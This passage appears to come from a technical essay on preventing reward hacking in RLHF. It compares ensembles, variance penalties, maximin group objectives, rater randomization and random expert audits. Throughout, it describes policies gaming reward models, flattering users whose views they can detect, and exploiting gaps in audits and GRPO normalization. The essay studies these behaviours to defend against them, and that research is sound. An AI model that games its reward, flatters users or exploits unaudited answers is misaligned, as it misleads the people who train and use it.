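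When the best of many responses was selected using five reward models trained on noisy labels, averaging their scores still allowed overoptimization. Using the lowest score prevented it, as did subtracting half the variance from the average. All three rules improved the final true score over that of a single reward model, by up to about 75%. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

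Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after working with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed more once a policy had trained on one of them. Reward models that shared a pretraining run disagreed less, so they made a weaker ensemble. When the researchers used a single reward model to pick the best of many Reddit summaries, the pick beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining, which takes much more compute, raised it to 90%.

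In these tests, the minimum did worst overall, while the mean was usually at or near the top. Cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task, where the scores may have been noisier. Noise could also explain why caution helped so much in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, which reversed a quarter of the labels and mostly used small reward models.

No ensemble prevented exploits that worked on every member. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the raters' data. The raters had shown no preference for lists, so the reward models shared this error. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more text. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. Eisenstein and colleagues think the policy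 had moved so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general limit on averaging reward models. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all reward models the process could produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models in the ensemble. If that average is biased, adding models doesn't remove the bias, just as adding raters doesn't remove an error they all share.

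### Discounting uncertain rewards

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show:

score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

A large β gives a score near the mean of the raters' rewards, and a β close to zero gives a score near the minimum. With the five raters, the exploit that fools four scores 0.71 when β is 1, 0.63 when β is 0.5 and 0.18 when β is 0.05. The honest answer scores 0.70 at every β, so it scores higher than the exploit when β is below about 0.86. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

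Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the KL penalty coefficient, τ, so the developer has no extra number to choose. They recommend the bell-curve version for small ensembles, although it can lower scores far too much. With β at 0.05, it scores the exploit at −0.38, lower than even the expert's rating. Estimating the variance from five scores also gives a typical error of 71%.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the reward instead of subtracting from it. With the settings used in the experiments, the rule is

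score = mean / (1 + model disagreement + rater disagreement)

where both kinds of disagreement are standard deviations. Ignoring model disagreement, the exploit that fools four gets 0.78/1.34 = 0.58 and loses to the honest answer.

Singha tested the rule on agents moving around a grid, where some squares offered a tempting reward but counted against the true objective. On the largest grid, the rule reduced visits to these traps by 93.6%. A smaller test compared versions of the agent to isolate the effect of each part of the method. The ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits, and one that measured rater disagreement and model disagreement without discounting for either made 13.5. An agent that discounted for rater disagreement alone made 9 visits, one that discounted for model disagreement alone made 4, and one that discounted for both made about 0.

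Singha used three simulated raters and made one of them five times as noisy on the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement marked the traps by design. Real raters might agree about a trap because it fools them all. The method also took two to three times as much computation, and in the smaller test the agent's true return was still negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 without the method.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their reward model predicts an interval for each reward, and they use held-out ratings to set the interval's width. Training with GRPO then gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. In one example, the prompt asked for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scored 8, but a long, repetitive one scored 20 and raised the group's average to 9. Ordinary GRPO therefore gave the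 good answer a negative advantage (−0.15) and the bad one a large positive one (+1.66).

Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking on three preference datasets, with little extra computation because they use only one reward model. But their guarantee that the intervals are wide enough assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones. Training changes the responses, so the guarantee may fail when the policy produces unusual ones.

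### Maximin objectives across groups

A developer can also apply the minimum to groups of raters instead of individuals. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model must serve some groups badly when preferences differ enough. The paper's lower bound on a group's loss is larger when the group is smaller and its preferences are more distinctive. In its example, most raters wanted positive movie reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The policy trained on a single reward learned to be positive and ignored length.

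Chakraborty and colleagues alternate between sorting the raters into groups and fitting a reward model to each group. They then train the policy to maximize the average reward of whichever group is worst off, minus the usual KL penalty. They report that this worked better than using a single reward model, both on GPT-2 and on a model with 7 billion parameters.

The maximin objective protects groups from neglect better than from exploits. Suppose response X scores 1 with one group and 0 with the other, Y does the reverse, and Z scores 0.4 with both. Scoring each response by the lower of its two group scores would favor Z. The maximin objective compares each group's average instead, so it favors alternating between X and Y, which gives each group an average of 0.5. If X and Y are exploits that each fool one group, the objective rewards using both. A policy that can tell which group a rater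 belongs to could score even higher by always giving each group the exploit that fools it.

Taking the minimum across groups also requires scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores fits the comparisons equally well and could change which group looks worst off. Eisenstein and colleagues solved the same problem in ensembles by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

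### When a minority values the answer

One objection to these rules is that they penalize disagreement whatever its cause. Suppose one of the five raters badly needs a certain answer and gives it 1.0, while the others give it 0.65. The answer's mean score is 0.72, so averaging ranks it above the honest answer that everyone scored at 0.7. The minimum and the standard-deviation penalty both score it at 0.65, which ranks it below the honest answer even though no rater strongly dislikes it.

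One reply is that majority voting already silences minorities, as *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues about tasks such as judging toxicity. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had labeled safe. A lone low score may therefore carry information, which taking the minimum score preserves. So cautious rules can protect a minority's objections, even though they suppress answers that only a minority rates highly.

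A developer might also choose a milder rule, such as subtracting 0.8 times the variance. This scores the exploit that fools four raters at 0.69 and the answer the minority needs at 0.70, which correctly ranks the exploit below the honest answer and the minority's answer above it. But the rule works only for multipliers between about 0.69 and 1.02, and a developer wouldn't know that range in advance. A simpler option is to reject any response that some rater scores below, say, 0.3, and rank the rest by their mean. That blocks the exploit and keeps the minority's answer, but it lets a single careless or hostile rater block any response.

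Another reply is to choose the weights openly. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes jury learning, which models each annotator separately and lets the developer decide how much weight each group gets. It also describes predicting the ratings of the group a statement is about, which could, for example, give low-income students more say over answers about student grants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that maximin and similar methods make the choice of weights more explicit, though some of this work is not yet settled practice.

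These replies don't fully answer the objection. Chua and colleagues point out that training that accounts for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Weighting groups differently changes which answer wins, but some people may still lose an answer that suited them better.

Raters may also be dishonest. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Taking the minimum rating lets any rater veto a response by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a median-based learning method that limits this kind of manipulation. Using the median of five ratings limits the influence of any single outlier, whether it comes from a dishonest rater or from the honest expert in the table.

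### Drawing the rater after the response is written

Changing who rates the responses can help even if the developer keeps using the mean. A policy that knows the rater can choose the best response for each one. If the developer draws the rater at random after the policy has written its response, the policy has to choose one response for the whole population. The highest average ratings it can get are

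with a perfect cue: E_i[ max_y R_i(y) ]

with no cue: max_y E_i[ R_i(y) ]

The first is never smaller than the second. In the earlier example of the chatbot that endorses its users' politics, the first is larger by 0.4 per answer.

Drawing a rater at random after the policy responds only helps if the prompt doesn't reveal who the rater will be. If a developer sends medical questions to doctors, the policy can use the question to predict that a doctor will judge the answer. When users rate their own conversations, the rater is fixed before the policy responds. The developer could ask a stranger to rate the response instead, but the stranger may not know what the user needed.

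Withholding cues has a similar drawback, and it is hard to do completely. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, even a user's favorite color was enough for the model to target that user. One compromise might be to show the policy the user's profile but have a stranger judge whether the answer suits the user. The policy could still adapt its explanations, but flattery aimed at the user would be rewarded only if the stranger also approved of it.

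None of this stops exploits that raise average approval without a cue.

### Random expert audits

An expert with more time or better tools may catch an exploit that fools the whole panel. Because experts are expensive, a developer might have them check a random sample of responses. If ordinary raters give the exploit 0.95, experts give it 0.1, and expert scores replace ordinary ones in the sample, experts would have to judge more than 29% of responses before the average favored the honest answer. If they judge fewer, the developer needs a larger penalty for the exploits they catch.

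Let g be the exploit's gain over an honest answer, a the share of responses audited, and P the penalty that replaces the gain when an audit catches the exploit. On average, using the exploit changes the reward by

(1 − a)g − aP

which is negative when

P > g(1 − a)/a

With a gain of 0.4 and a 5% audit rate, the penalty must exceed 0.4 × 0.95/0.05 = 7.6. This is the break-even rule for susceptible minorities again, with the audits acting as a 5% minority that objects very strongly. If experts miss half of the exploits they check, the effective audit rate is halved:

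| Audit rate | Penalty needed if experts catch every exploit | Penalty needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6 | 79.6 |
| 5% | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Audits work by lowering the exploit's expected reward. A 5% chance of a 7.6-point penalty cancels the exploit's average gain of 0.38 points, and so would subtracting 0.4 every time. A 1-point penalty would be just as unpredictable, but the exploit would still gain 0.33 on average, so training would still reinforce it. Auditing a random sample of answers saves the experts' time. It also stops the policy from learning which answers go unaudited, as it could if experts audited only medical answers.

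Rare, large penalties also make training noisier. With a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 10, the exploit loses 0.12 on average, but the standard deviation is about 2.3, so the standard error takes roughly 360 uses of the exploit to shrink to the size of the average loss. Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If experts wrongly reject half of the unusual but correct answers they check, those answers lose about 0.25 on average, and training may eliminate them.

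The training method can also cancel the penalty. Suppose a GRPO group contains four honest answers and four exploits that each earn 0.4 more. A 5% audit has an 81% chance of checking none of the exploits, in which case each gets an advantage of +0.94. If the audit catches one, dividing by the group's standard deviation limits that response's advantage to about −2.5, however large the penalty. Even with an unlimited penalty, the exploits' average advantage is still about +0.7, so training makes them more common. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the full penalty, and the 7.6-point threshold would apply again.
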